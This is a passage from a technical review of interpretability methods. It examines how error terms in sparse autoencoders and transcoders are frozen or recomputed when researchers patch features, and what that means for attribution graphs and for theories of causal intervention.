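The researcher then clamps the MLP outputs to these values and lets the original model compute everything after the range. Attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

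Since $y^{(\ell)}$ is the full original output, the clamped value contains the original error and the original contributions of all other features. Inside the range, constrained patching therefore freezes the errors and every feature except the edited one. After the range, the original MLPs run on the altered stream, so the errors there are in effect recomputed.

Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond to an edit. The researcher edits a feature, encodes the altered stream at the next layer, decodes the new coefficients, and repeats this to the end of the range. The resulting stream then goes back into the original model. Responses inside the range come from the transcoder, so any MLP response that its features miss is lost. Ameisen and colleagues warn that repeated encoding and decoding often causes cascading errors, and prefer constrained patching for checking graphs.

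The table shows the results of these methods on the example when feature 1 is set to zero and the real layer-2 MLP returns $(0, 3.6)$ for the altered stream. In the iterative row, errors inside the range are assumed constant, as in the local replacement model.

| Procedure | Feature 2's contribution | Error at layer 2 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the graph | 2.7 | 0.5 | −1.8 |
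| Constrained patching, layer 1 only | 2.7 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| Constrained patching, layers 1 and 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Iterative patching, layers 1 and 2 | 2.7 | 0.5 | −1.8 |

When constrained patching covers both layers, feature 2's encoder still computes a score of 2.7 from the altered stream, but this changes nothing because the clamped MLP output contains the old contribution of 3.5, so only the direct effect on the output remains. Iterative patching over both layers matches the graph exactly, but only because both rest on the same assumption about the errors. Only patching layer 1 by itself shows how the real MLP responds.

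The result can thus depend on where the range ends, and Ameisen and colleagues use this to find out where a feature acts. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". According to the graph, features for "Analytics" act mostly through features at layer 13 and beyond that promote acronyms containing an A. If so, the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should stay steady as long as the range ends before layer 13, then weaken as the range extends over the layers that pass the effect on. They check the graph by looking for this pattern.

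### Which links an intervention can test

Ameisen and colleagues note that direct links between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed" in these experiments. An edge is calculated by passing the edited feature's direction through fixed linear maps and then the target's encoder. If the range of edited layers ends at the target's layer, the researcher has clamped every MLP output in between, and the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Seeing the target change as predicted is therefore weak evidence that the graph describes the real model.

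Suppose a graph shows one feature exciting a second, which excites a third, which promotes a certain word. Suppressing the first feature lowers the second almost automatically, so the informative test is whether the third feature and the word also respond. That depends on the real MLPs after the range, whose errors are free to change. If the third feature and the word respond as predicted, ignoring changes in the errors probably did little harm on that path.

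Many of the published checks pass this kind of test. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the features for a sum ending in 5 weakened as well, while those for the approximate size of the sum mostly survived. The model then confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. (The pattern isn't perfect. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same logic suggests 92.)

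The agreement between attribution graphs and interventions is weaker evidence where the experimental design favors it. In one test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each graph and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the changes in later features and the influence the graph assigned. They clamped each feature's own layer and the next two, so the clamping itself produces some of the agreement for targets in those layers. In the case studies, they typically tried the intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which also makes agreement more likely.

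They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values because setting them to zero barely changed the output. They suspect their interventions capture only part of the mechanisms. Frozen errors could contribute to this by preserving information about a concept throughout the clamped range.

These checks cover selected paths. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the whole local replacement model with the original model and found that the two diverge over successive layers.

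### How circuit-tracer treats errors

Most researchers outside Anthropic make attribution graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) that follows the original method closely. Its PyPI description lists features, error nodes and input tokens as sources of edges, and only features and output tokens as targets.

The library offers constrained patching, iterative patching and direct-effects patching, with iterative patching as the default. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) says that an edit with the library multiplies the change in the coefficients by the feature directions and adds the result to the output of the corresponding MLP while the model runs. On this description, the original MLPs keep running on the input they receive, so later errors are recomputed and the result is close to a total effect. This differs from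 iterative patching as Ameisen and colleagues describe it, where the transcoder computes the responses inside the range.

An attribution graph's predictions assume that the errors stay frozen, but a default intervention lets them change. If the prediction and the intervention's result disagree, the change in the errors is one possible reason.

Hanna and colleagues use constrained patching in their own demonstration. Gemma-2-2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains a group of features for Texas. They multiplied these features by −4, set the features for California to 10 times their original values on a similar prompt about Oakland, and constrained the edit to layers 16 to 21. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.303, while "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087. The model has 26 layers, numbered from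 0, so only the errors in the last four could respond. The result is good evidence that these features can determine the answer, but it gives little evidence of how errors in the middle layers would respond to replacing Texas with California.

Hanna and Ameisen used direct-effects patching, which blocks all indirect routes, to study planning in Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must output "an" before "accountant". The attribution graphs contain features for the planned noun, which feed into features that promote "a" or "an". Setting the planning features to zero made models less likely to output "an" where it was correct, and multiplying them by 5 helped on examples the models had gotten wrong.

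To test whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits with the model's other features frozen. Zeroing the planning features then did less damage, and multiplying them hurt as often as it helped. They conclude that the features for "a" and "an" are an important intermediate step. The experiment rules out a purely direct effect. But if the library freezes whole MLP outputs here, as constrained patching does, it also freezes the later errors, and some of the missing effect could have passed through those. Restoring the response of only the "a" and "an" features would separate their contribution from that of the errors.

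Software bugs can also distort error nodes. According to Decode Research's *Releases*, the library's version notes, version 0.3.1 corrected the errors for skip transcoders, which include an added linear map. Earlier versions left this map's output out of the prediction they subtracted from the true output, so the error included everything the map explained. This inflated the error nodes and their edges in graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made with skip transcoders. Completeness scores from such graphs need to be recomputed.

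### Graph methods since March 2025

Later work has changed the dictionaries more than the treatment of errors. The largest change to that treatment came in July 2025, when Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al.) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying a vector at that token with one at the current token. Splitting each vector into features, bias and error turns the product into a sum over pairs, such as a feature at one token with a feature at the other. Some pairs include an error, so this method shows how errors influence where the model attends, which the original graphs leave out.

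For these graphs, Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. They had tried other dictionaries that predict attention outputs, but errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. A residual-stream SAE instead encodes the whole stream afresh at each layer. However, edges now pass through the original MLPs and are no longer linear, so they may hold only near the prompt in question. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended and used "correct answer" features on the option 1945, but the researchers still couldn't fully trace how those features arose because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

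Methods built on transcoders have continued to treat errors as constants. Hanna and Ameisen did so in April 2026, as did *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) in May, and both also fixed attention patterns and normalization. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and also stores each error as a constant with only outgoing edges. In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described the method in its original form and cautioned that the resulting circuits may cover only part of the model's mechanism.

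*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) leaves error nodes out of its attribution graphs. It trains transcoders to imitate the difference between a base model and a version trained for reasoning, then adds them to the base model. The graphs trace text written by this combined model. Because the transcoders are part of the model being explained, there is no mismatch between them and the model for an error term to represent. According to the paper, graphs explaining text written by the actual reasoning model would need error nodes.

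## How far frozen errors depart from the model's own response

Predictions made with frozen errors match the real model only if the edit would have left those errors almost unchanged. Measurements so far suggest that edits often change them substantially. When Anthropic's researchers perturbed a model and its local replacement model, which holds every error constant, the responses were similar one layer later but then diverged. In a smaller and cleaner test on Pythia-70M, freezing the error at one later layer predicted the edit's effect on the output less accurately than assuming no effect.

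### The same perturbation in two models

According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), perturbing a replacement model should have the same effect as perturbing the original. The constant errors guarantee that the two models agree on the unedited prompt, so that agreement is not evidence that they respond the same way to perturbations.

Ameisen and colleagues tested their 18-layer model this way, perturbing single token positions. They changed an earlier feature, added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or added a random direction. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activation from the perturbed one and compared this difference between the two models. They consider changes to earlier features the most realistic. Random directions may have little to do with anything the model uses, and encoder vectors are the directions the replacement model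 is most sensitive to.

One layer after the perturbation, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. (For the largest dictionary, the cosine ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8.) If the replacement model's response is $r$ times as long as the original's and the cosine between them is $c$, the normalized error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$ this is exactly 0.4, so the averages fit a response of the right length that points about 37 degrees away from the true one. They also fit a response that is 40 percent too short.

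These scores probably make the transcoder look more accurate than it is. If the compared activations are residual-stream vectors, as the setup suggests, both responses include the original perturbation, which the stream carries forward in either model. Suppose this shared part has length 1, and each model's MLP adds a response of length 0.5 at right angles to it and to the other model's response. The cosine is then 0.8 and the normalized error 0.4, even though the MLP responses have nothing in common. The real MLP responses probably do overlap, but the two scores aren't enough to determine how much.

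The discrepancies compound over further layers. The direction of the predicted response gets worse gradually, but its size can be far off. A response twice as long as it should be has a normalized error of 1.8 even at a cosine of 0.8, whereas predicting no response scores 1. Larger dictionaries do slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they reconstruct the MLP outputs more closely, so a smaller error term isn't necessarily safer to freeze. Per-layer transcoders do about as well on direction, and their normalized error is lower after one layer, but it then grows slightly faster in the largest ones.

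This comparison cannot isolate the effect of freezing the errors, because the local replacement model also fixes the normalization denominators. Attention doesn't contribute to the gap, since the researchers fixed the attention patterns in both models. In the original model, a perturbation that lengthens the residual stream vector also raises the denominator, which reduces what the next sublayer receives. Fixing the denominators removes this damping, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why the sizes are so inaccurate. Running the local replacement model with frozen errors and recomputed normalization would separate the two causes.

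The same paper's rank correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and ablation effects, described in the previous section, is compatible with these discrepancies. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the effects, so it would be the same if every real effect were half the predicted size. The researchers also took absolute values, because their influence score has no sign, so the test can't detect an effect in the wrong direction. The correlation does support using the graph to find which features matter. Influence along all paths was also a better predictor of how much ablating a feature changed the output than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output.

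### Small edits change which features the next SAE selects

Li avoids the problem with normalization by studying one later SAE at a time and running the model's own block on the edited activations. Four of the five public pairs of TopK SAEs mentioned earlier are for versions of Pythia-70M, and each SAE in those pairs selects 16 of its 32,768 features. The fifth pair is for Pythia-160M, and its SAEs select 32. At 512 positions in held-out text, Li scaled each selected feature of the earlier SAE, one at a time, and recorded the effect on the later SAE.

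| Change to one feature | Share of cases in which the next SAE's selection changes |
|---|---|
| Reduced by a tenth | 19–25% |
| Halved | 56–71% |
| Set to zero | 74–89% |

The selection changes this easily because only a few of the many features are selected, and the best unselected feature typically falls only 0.008 to 0.018 below the cutoff. For scale, activations at layer 4 of Pythia-70M lie about 13 units from their mean on average. Better reconstruction doesn't prevent the changes. The Pythia-160M SAEs leave only 6 to 7 percent of the variance unexplained, the least of the five pairs, yet zeroing a feature still changed the selection in 89 percent of cases.

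When the selection changes, the features that enter or leave it account for an average of 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in the coefficients. Each such feature's coefficient typically changes 6 to 10 times as much as its score, because the coefficient jumps between zero and roughly the cutoff.

A standard attribution graph misses these jumps because it predicts how each later score will change but applies the changes only to features that were active before the edit. Li measures the error relative to the true change in the coefficients, so a perfect prediction has an error of 0 and predicting no change has an error of 1. When one feature is zeroed, the standard graph's median error is 0.74 to 0.80 on the five pairs. Li proposes a margin graph, which adds the predicted changes to all 32,768 scores and applies the TopK rule again. Its median error is 0.03 to 0.13.

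The remaining error comes from the curvature of the model's block, which the graph treats as linear. The margin graph's advantage shrinks when many features are ablated together. On the main Pythia-70M pair, zeroing all 16 selected features at once gives an error of 0.67 for the margin graph and 0.63 for the standard one. Recomputing the coefficients exactly was also faster on a data-center GPU, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 edits compared with 10.3 for the margin graph, so Li recommends exact recomputation to anyone who only needs the new coefficients.

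### Why the later error has to move

When the selection of features changes, the entering and leaving features alone typically change the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times the length of the activation's change. The whole reconstruction changes by 1.41 to 1.82 times that length, and the cosine between its change and the activation's is only 0.27 to 0.50. The reconstruction therefore changes too much and largely in the wrong direction. The error accounts for the rest of the activation's change, so it cancels the excess.

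Putting these medians into the formula used above for the two models gives a rough estimate that the error's change is about 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the activation's change. Freezing the error leaves out this change. Ignoring the edit and keeping the old activation would be a smaller mistake, equal in length to the activation's change.

An example shows where the excess comes from. Suppose a later TopK SAE has two features, 1 and 2, with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and keeps only the stronger one. An edit moves the activation from $(1.00, 0.99)$ to $(1.02, 1.04)$. The SAE selects feature 1 before the edit, leaving $(0, 0.99)$ as error, and selects feature 2 after the edit.

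| Later features | Later error | Resulting activation | Distance from the true activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact new coefficients | Recomputed | (1.02, 1.04) | 0 |
| Original selection, coefficient updated | Frozen | (1.02, 0.99) | 0.050 |
| Unchanged | Frozen | (1.00, 0.99) | 0.054 |
| Exact new coefficients | Frozen | (0, 2.03) | 1.42 |

In the last row, the activation contains feature 2's direction twice, because the SAE's reconstruction now includes it and the frozen error still does. Feature 1's direction is missing because the feature is no longer active and the frozen error never included it. Recomputing the error removes the duplicate and restores the missing direction. The second row's features are less accurate, but its activation is much closer to the true one because it doesn't swap feature 1 for feature 2.

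### A test on subject-verb agreement

Li then tested whether this affects the model's output, using the main Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4. As in the earlier agreement tests, a second noun comes before the verb, but here it always differs in number from the first ("The author near the cabinets"). Li measured the logit (the model's raw score for a next token) of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

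On each of 200 prompts, Li multiplied each selected feature of the layer-3 SAE at the last token by 0, 0.5 or 0.9, then ran the model normally to find the true effect. Li then returned to the unedited run, put the predicted coefficients into the layer-4 SAE, kept that SAE's old error, and let the model continue from there. The main results cover the 4,893 edits, out of 9,600, whose true effect on the measure was at least 0.034 logits in size.

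| What goes into layer 4, with the old error | Mean difference from the true effect (logits) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Standard graph's coefficients | 0.146 | 0.071 |
| Standard graph's coefficients plus random new features | 0.185 | 0.099 |
| No change | 0.237 | 0.116 |
| Exact coefficients | 0.269 | 0.140 |
| Margin graph's coefficients | 0.285 | 0.149 |

The row for exact coefficients most directly shows the inaccuracy caused by freezing the error term. Li took those coefficients from the model's actual response, so only the frozen error makes the patched activation inaccurate. The patch gives the effect through features, which differs from the total effect by 0.269 logits on average. The total effect averages 0.237 logits in absolute value, so on this task the average gap is larger than the average effect.

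Li also patched the exact coefficients together with the recomputed error, on a separate set of prompts. The result matched the true effect to within $2.3 \times 10^{-13}$ logits, as the definition of the error requires. This check rules out a bug in the patching code as the source of the 0.269.

The ranking in the table is nearly the reverse of the ranking by coefficient accuracy. The margin graph predicts the coefficients far better than the standard graph, yet its mean error on the output is 95 percent higher, and it came closer to the true effect on only 22 percent of the edits. The standard graph probably does better because it makes two mistakes that partly offset each other. It leaves out the jump in the features, and the frozen error leaves out the change that would have cancelled that jump. The margin graph met none of the criteria Li had set before seeing the results, which included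 an error at least 20 percent below the standard graph's.

The entering features cause much of the error. The mean error rises from 0.146 to 0.247 when the standard graph's coefficients include the entering features that the margin graph predicts, although these features account for only 8 percent of the true effect. They raise the error more than the same number of randomly chosen features do, possibly because later layers are more sensitive to features that nearly fit the prompt.

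Making the edit smaller doesn't solve the problem. When Li zeroed a feature, the margin graph's error was 14 percent higher than that of predicting no change. It was 26 percent higher when Li halved the feature and 58 percent higher when Li reduced it by a tenth. This is what the jumps should produce, because their size depends on the cutoff and not on the size of the edit. (Only 566 of the smallest edits had a large enough effect to be included, so the last figure comes from an unusual subset.)

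### Freezing an error between two blocks

Li also tested how freezing affects features in later layers. Li edited a feature at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and predicted the feature coefficients at layer 5, using a linear approximation of the block between layers 4 and 5. Li compared predictions that pass only the change in the layer-4 reconstruction into that block, which is the same as freezing the layer-4 error, with predictions that pass in the change in the whole activation, which lets the error respond.

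| Change passed on from layer 4 | Median error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction, from the standard graph | 0.884 |
| Reconstruction, from the margin graph | 0.999 |
| Reconstruction, from exact coefficients | 0.996 |
| Whole activation, predicted from derivatives | 0.053 |
| Whole activation, exact | 0.029 |

An error of 1 again means the prediction is no better than predicting no change. With the layer-4 error frozen, the prediction for layer 5 was therefore almost useless, even with perfect knowledge of the layer-4 features. The linear approximation is accurate for the true change in the activation (last row). It may be less accurate for the larger change in the reconstruction, so running the real block could give somewhat different figures in the first three rows.

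Li also divided the change at layer 4 into the part from features near the cutoff, the part from features further away, and the remainder that the decoded features miss. Passing on any one of these alone gave an error between 0.92 and 1.06. If the parts largely cancel, as the earlier measurements suggest, no single part should predict the result.

Li concludes that a prediction spanning several blocks should be made in the residual stream, with an SAE used only at the last layer. The pass-through gradient in sparse feature circuits has a similar effect. Experiments that freeze errors at many layers, such as Li and Subramani's on Gemma-2-2B, are more exposed to the gap between frozen errors and the model's own response. The size of that gap will depend on their SAEs, which differ from the ones Li tested.

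### How far the results carry over

ReLU SAEs behave differently because their coefficients rise smoothly from zero. Li tested one public pair of ReLU SAEs, on layers 3 and 4 of a version of Pythia-70M. Zeroing an earlier feature switched at least one later feature on or off in 69 percent of cases, but the switched features accounted for only 5 percent of the squared change in the coefficients. Their decoded contribution was 0.045 times the length of the activation's change. The standard graph also predicted the coefficients well, with a median error of 0.075.

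Freezing the error would still lose much of the model's response on this pair. Over all edits, the reconstruction's change was 0.64 times as long as the activation's, with a cosine of 0.60 between them. By the same rough calculation as before, the error's change is about 0.8 times as long as the activation's. With TopK SAEs, freezing leaves an excess in place, but here it would mainly make the response too small, because the features capture only part of it. Li did not run the agreement test on the ReLU pair, so the effect on the output is unknown. The ReLU and TopK SAEs also come from different libraries and had different training budgets, so the selection rule may not explain the whole difference.

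JumpReLU probably falls in between. Its coefficients also jump at a threshold, but each feature has its own threshold, so one feature can become active without deactivating another. The cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues tested use JumpReLU, and such jumps may contribute to the discrepancies they found, though neither paper measures this.

The choice of training run matters too. Li trained SAEs on Pythia-70M from several random seeds and tried to rewrite one SAE's attribution graph in terms of another's features. Combinations of all the second SAE's features reproduced 85 percent of the graph's squared size, but combinations of only the selected features reproduced 47 percent. Adding back the tenth of the unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the loss. Information that one SAE assigns to a selected feature can therefore end up in another SAE's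 error. Researchers who freeze errors could then get different effects through features from two equally good SAEs, although Li did not test this.

The output results come from one pair of SAEs, one task and a model with 70 million parameters. Li had planned a second task, in which the model would repeat a pattern from earlier in the prompt, but dropped it because the model preferred the right answer on only 44 percent of trial prompts. Each edit in the agreement test changed a single feature at the last token. The selection changes and the excess in the reconstruction are better established, since they appear in all five public pairs and in the eight pairs Li trained. SAE errors may respond less in larger models, but nobody seems to have published the measurement.

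### Other experiments

Li's agreement test appears to be the only published experiment that compares frozen and recomputed later errors while keeping everything else the same. Most recent work on editing features, including that of Guo and colleagues, uses a single SAE, so there are no later errors to freeze or recompute. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) zeroed groups of features at the last token and kept the error at that layer. The ablations lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. These are total effects, and the paper does not report how much of them passes through later features.

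Studies with SAEs at several layers often leave the errors out instead. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction then shifts the next SAE's input. To counter this, Poduval and colleagues use a linear map to predict part of each later activation from the previous layer's reconstruction, and give the SAE only the remainder. Changes that the map can predict then no longer distort the SAE's input. The method reduces the harm from running a model on reconstructions, but it doesn't measure how an error would change in response to an edit.

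*Circuit-Diff* (2026) gives indirect evidence that errors respond to edits, in this case to a model's weights. The researchers changed one stored fact at a time with MEMIT, a method that rewrites facts in MLP weights, and built attribution graphs before and after each edit with the same cross-layer transcoder. On prompts that ask for the changed fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the median completeness score by about 0.06. Both scores changed little on prompts about related facts that the edit should not affect. The researchers attribute the drop to error nodes absorbing whatever the transcoder can no longer model. Training the transcoder further on the edited model's activations, using general text, did not restore the replacement score.

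## Does freezing the error make a cleaner intervention?

The argument for freezing the error is that a causal experiment should change one thing and leave everything else alone. This is a good reason to keep the old error at the edited layer. It is a much weaker reason to freeze errors at later layers, because those errors change as a result of the edit, and holding them fixed requires another intervention at each of those layers.

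### The argument for freezing

In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward defined an ideal intervention, and much of the later writing on causal experiments starts from that definition. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, restates it as three conditions on an intervention that changes a cause $X$ to study its effect on an outcome $Y$:

- It sets $X$ by itself, so that $X$ no longer depends on its usual causes.
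- It affects $Y$ only along routes that pass through $X$.
- It is statistically independent of any other cause of $Y$ that acts along a route avoiding $X$.

In a drug trial, researchers toss a coin to decide who takes the drug, regardless of what a doctor would have prescribed. The control group takes a placebo, so swallowing a pill can't explain the result. Because the toss is random, it is unrelated to how ill the patients were.

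A researcher who edits a feature meets the first and third conditions easily, because the code overwrites the coefficient whatever the prompt. The argument for freezing rests on the second:

1. An ideal intervention on a feature affects the output only through that feature.
2. The error term is a separate variable that also affects the output.
3. If the error changes too, the edit reaches the output by a second route, so the researcher should hold the error fixed.

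A fat-handed intervention changes other variables along with its target. *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) defines it as an intervention that influences its final effect along two or more causal paths. On this argument, recomputing the error makes an edit fat-handed, and freezing the error prevents that.

Freezing the error term also resembles Pearl's method for counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose a formula predicts exam scores as 10 points per hour of study. A student who studied for 4 hours scored 55, so 15 points came from something the formula leaves out, such as talent or luck. To work out what the same student would have scored after 6 hours, Pearl's method keeps those 15 points and changes only the hours, which gives 75. In the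 same way, a researcher who freezes the error term subtracts the reconstruction from the activation on the original prompt, keeps the difference and adds it to the new reconstruction.

### Routes that pass through the edited feature

At the edited layer, freezing the error does make a cleaner intervention. Using a donor prompt's error, or dropping the error during the edit, would add a second change to the intended one.

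A later error, by contrast, changes because the edited feature changed. The route from the edit through that error to the output therefore also passes through the feature, and Woodward's second condition allows it. Similarly, if patients in a painkiller trial walk more because they are in less pain, and walking speeds their recovery, the faster recovery is part of the drug's effect and doesn't make the trial fat-handed.

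Freezing later errors therefore adds interventions. Suppose a researcher has an SAE on the residual stream after each layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has layers 0 to 25, and edits a feature at layer 5. Freezing the later errors means overriding the model's computation at 20 more layers, usually at many token positions in each.

The argument does apply to the question of how the later features affect the output. As an intervention on those features, the original edit is fat-handed, because it also affects the output through the later errors. Freezing those errors blocks that path. Woodward's theory covers this case in its definition of a direct cause. As Baumgartner and Gebharter quote it, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on $X$ changes $Y$ while every other variable in the set stays fixed. So whether to freeze later errors depends on whether the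 researcher wants a total effect or a direct one, not on the definition of an ideal intervention.

### Is the error outside noise?

In the exam example, keeping the 15 points is reasonable because talent and luck don't depend on how long the student studied. The error term, however, is a function of the activation, which an intervention can change. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small neural network as a Pearl-style causal model in which the only external variable is the input. There is no extra randomness inside the network, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation and therefore every error term.

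An SAE's error is more like a fault in the formula for exam scores. Suppose that only study time matters, and that the true score is 55 after 4 hours but 65 after 6, because the extra hours help less. The formula predicts 40 and 60, so its error is 15 points at 4 hours but only 5 at 6 hours. Someone who kept the 15-point error would predict 75 for 6 hours, which is 10 points too high.

Applied strictly, Pearl's method supports recomputing the errors. The outside variable to infer and hold fixed is the prompt, which the researcher already knows. The researcher should then recompute everything that depends on the edited feature, including the later errors. Freezing the errors gives a correct counterfactual only for a model in which they are constants, such as the local replacement model behind an attribution graph.

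### How closely errors follow activations

The error could be a function of the activation and still behave much like noise, if the function were complicated enough. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark measured how well a linear function of the activation predicts the error vector. They studied 329 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting a function for each SAE on 150,000 activations and testing it on another 97,000.

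The linear functions explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. They predicted the error's squared length better, explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variance. Reconstructions that are too short don't fully explain these results, because shortening alone would leave an error parallel to the activation. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, but the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only around 0.5.

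If errors were unrelated to activations, all these percentages would be close to zero. The linear functions also suggest how an error might respond to an edit. If $B$ is the matrix that predicts the error and the activation changes by $\delta$, the predictable part of the error changes by $B\delta$. Freezing the error leaves out that change.

The percentages are only a rough guide because they are averages over ordinary text. An edit changes the activation in a particular direction, and the error may respond more or less to that change than it does on average. The unpredictable part of the error can also change, and with a TopK SAE it can do so abruptly when different features are selected.

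Better SAEs may not solve this problem. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, the share of the activation that neither the SAE nor a linear function explains stays roughly constant as the SAE gets wider, if the number of active features stays the same. A wider SAE mainly removes the predictable part of the error and leaves the part whose response to an edit is hardest to forecast. A linear function therefore explains less of a wider SAE's error, even though the error hasn't necessarily become more like noise.

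### How the model responds to errors

In GPT-2 Small, the rest of the model responds strongly to SAE errors, so they are not noise in the sense of having little effect. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced the model's activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, and Gurnee called the errors pathological.

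Much of the gap came from the random directions Gurnee used for comparison. They were equally likely to point anywhere, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reproduced Gurnee's result, then moved each activation along the difference between two other activations, which were either real or randomly generated with realistic variances and correlations. At layer 6, perturbations based on the generated activations changed the output about as much as SAE errors of the same length. At other layers, the two effects were generally closer than with Gurnee's directions, but how close varied considerably.

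Engels and colleagues summarize this work as showing that the effect disappears with the better baseline. That is a little too strong, because Lee and Heimersheim leave the differences between layers as an open question.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that SAE reconstructions are fairly realistic. The researchers moved activations step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest. With fixed-size steps, the average was step 41.1 for targets taken from the model's own activations, 41.5 for SAE reconstructions of such targets and 52.5 for random targets.

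SAE errors therefore seem less strange than they did in early 2024, but the model's output is still, on average, about as sensitive to them as to a realistic change of the same size. If freezing leaves out a large change in an error, there is no reason to expect the output to be unaffected. Leaving out a small change may not matter much, because Lee and Heimersheim found that the output typically stays almost constant over short distances. None of these experiments measured how the output responds to the change in an error that follows an edit, so they can't show which case is typical.

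### Variables tied by definition

The argument for freezing assumes that the error is a separate variable that a researcher could hold fixed while changing the features. Baumgartner and Gebharter explain why this can be impossible when the relation between two variables isn't causal.

Their example is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. The folding consists of certain cells releasing potassium ions, losing pressure and collapsing. The leaves can't fold without some change in these cells, so anything that causes the folding must also change the cells. This effect on the cells doesn't pass through the folding, because the folding consists of the cell changes and doesn't cause them. Touching a mimosa is therefore a fat-handed way to change its movement, however careful the touch.

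Similarly, an SAE computes its features and its error from one activation vector, and the model receives only that vector. A researcher can change the features or the error only by changing the vector, which generally changes both.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the edit leaves the features at the later layer with coefficients 0 and 0.8, and the researcher wants to freeze the error at its old value, $(-1.2, -0.6)$. But every activation that the SAE encodes as 0 and 0.8 has an error along $(-0.8, 0.6)$, so no activation has both those coefficients and the old error. The researcher can still add the old error to the edited reconstruction and send the model the sum, $(-0.72, 0.04)$. If the SAE encodes that activation, however, both coefficients are 0 and the error is $(-0.72, 0.04)$, so the second coefficient and the error both differ from the values the researcher chose.

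A general condition follows from the definitions. An active feature's coefficient is the dot product of its encoder vector $w_j$ with the activation, and the activation is the reconstruction plus the error. Leaving out biases, a set of coefficients $c$ and an error $\epsilon$ can therefore belong to the same activation only if, for every active feature $j$,

$$w_j \cdot \epsilon = c_j - \sum_i c_i\, w_j \cdot v_i$$

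The right-hand side depends only on the coefficients, so they determine one component of the error for each active feature. The SAEs in Li's agreement test have 16 active features in a 512-dimensional space, so the coefficients determine the error in 16 dimensions. In the other 496, the error can vary as long as no inactive feature rises above the cutoff.

The problem is therefore a matter of degree. Suppose each active feature's encoder vector has a dot product of 1 with that feature's direction and 0 with the directions of the other active features. The right-hand side is then zero for any coefficients, and the old error fits the new coefficients as long as the same features stay active. Freezing is nearly consistent when the active features barely overlap and the edit switches nothing on or off. It is least consistent in TopK SAEs, where even a small edit often changes which features are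 selected.

*Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) amended the interventionist theory of causation to answer criticisms about variables that depend on one another non-causally. In Baumgartner and Gebharter's reconstruction of the amended theory, an experimenter doesn't have to hold fixed the variables that are tied to the cause or the outcome in this way. An edit that also changes the error could then still be a proper intervention on the features, so a clean intervention would no longer require freezing the error.

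The amendment has a drawback that also applies to recomputing. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that if every available intervention changes two variables together, the results fit more than one account of how those variables are related. Similarly, if an edit changes both the features and the error at a later layer, we can't tell from the total effect which of them changed the output.

Philosophers still disagree about the wider question of how experiments can identify the parts of a mechanism. Baumgartner and Gebharter were criticizing an account by Carl Craver. Craver, Glennan and Povich responded to such criticisms with a new theory in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, and Baumgartner and Casini have since examined that theory in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. The point about SAEs doesn't depend on the outcome of this debate, because the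 equation that defines the error already gives its relationship to the features.

### Activations the model would not produce

Freezing the errors at later layers after an edit generally forces activations that the model would not have produced itself. That alone isn't enough reason to reject an experiment, since clamping a feature to ten times its maximum also creates an activation that no ordinary text would produce. But if the errors are recomputed, everything after the edit is the real model's response to that activation. Freezing them alters the activations again at each layer, so the layers that follow respond to both the edit and the freezing.

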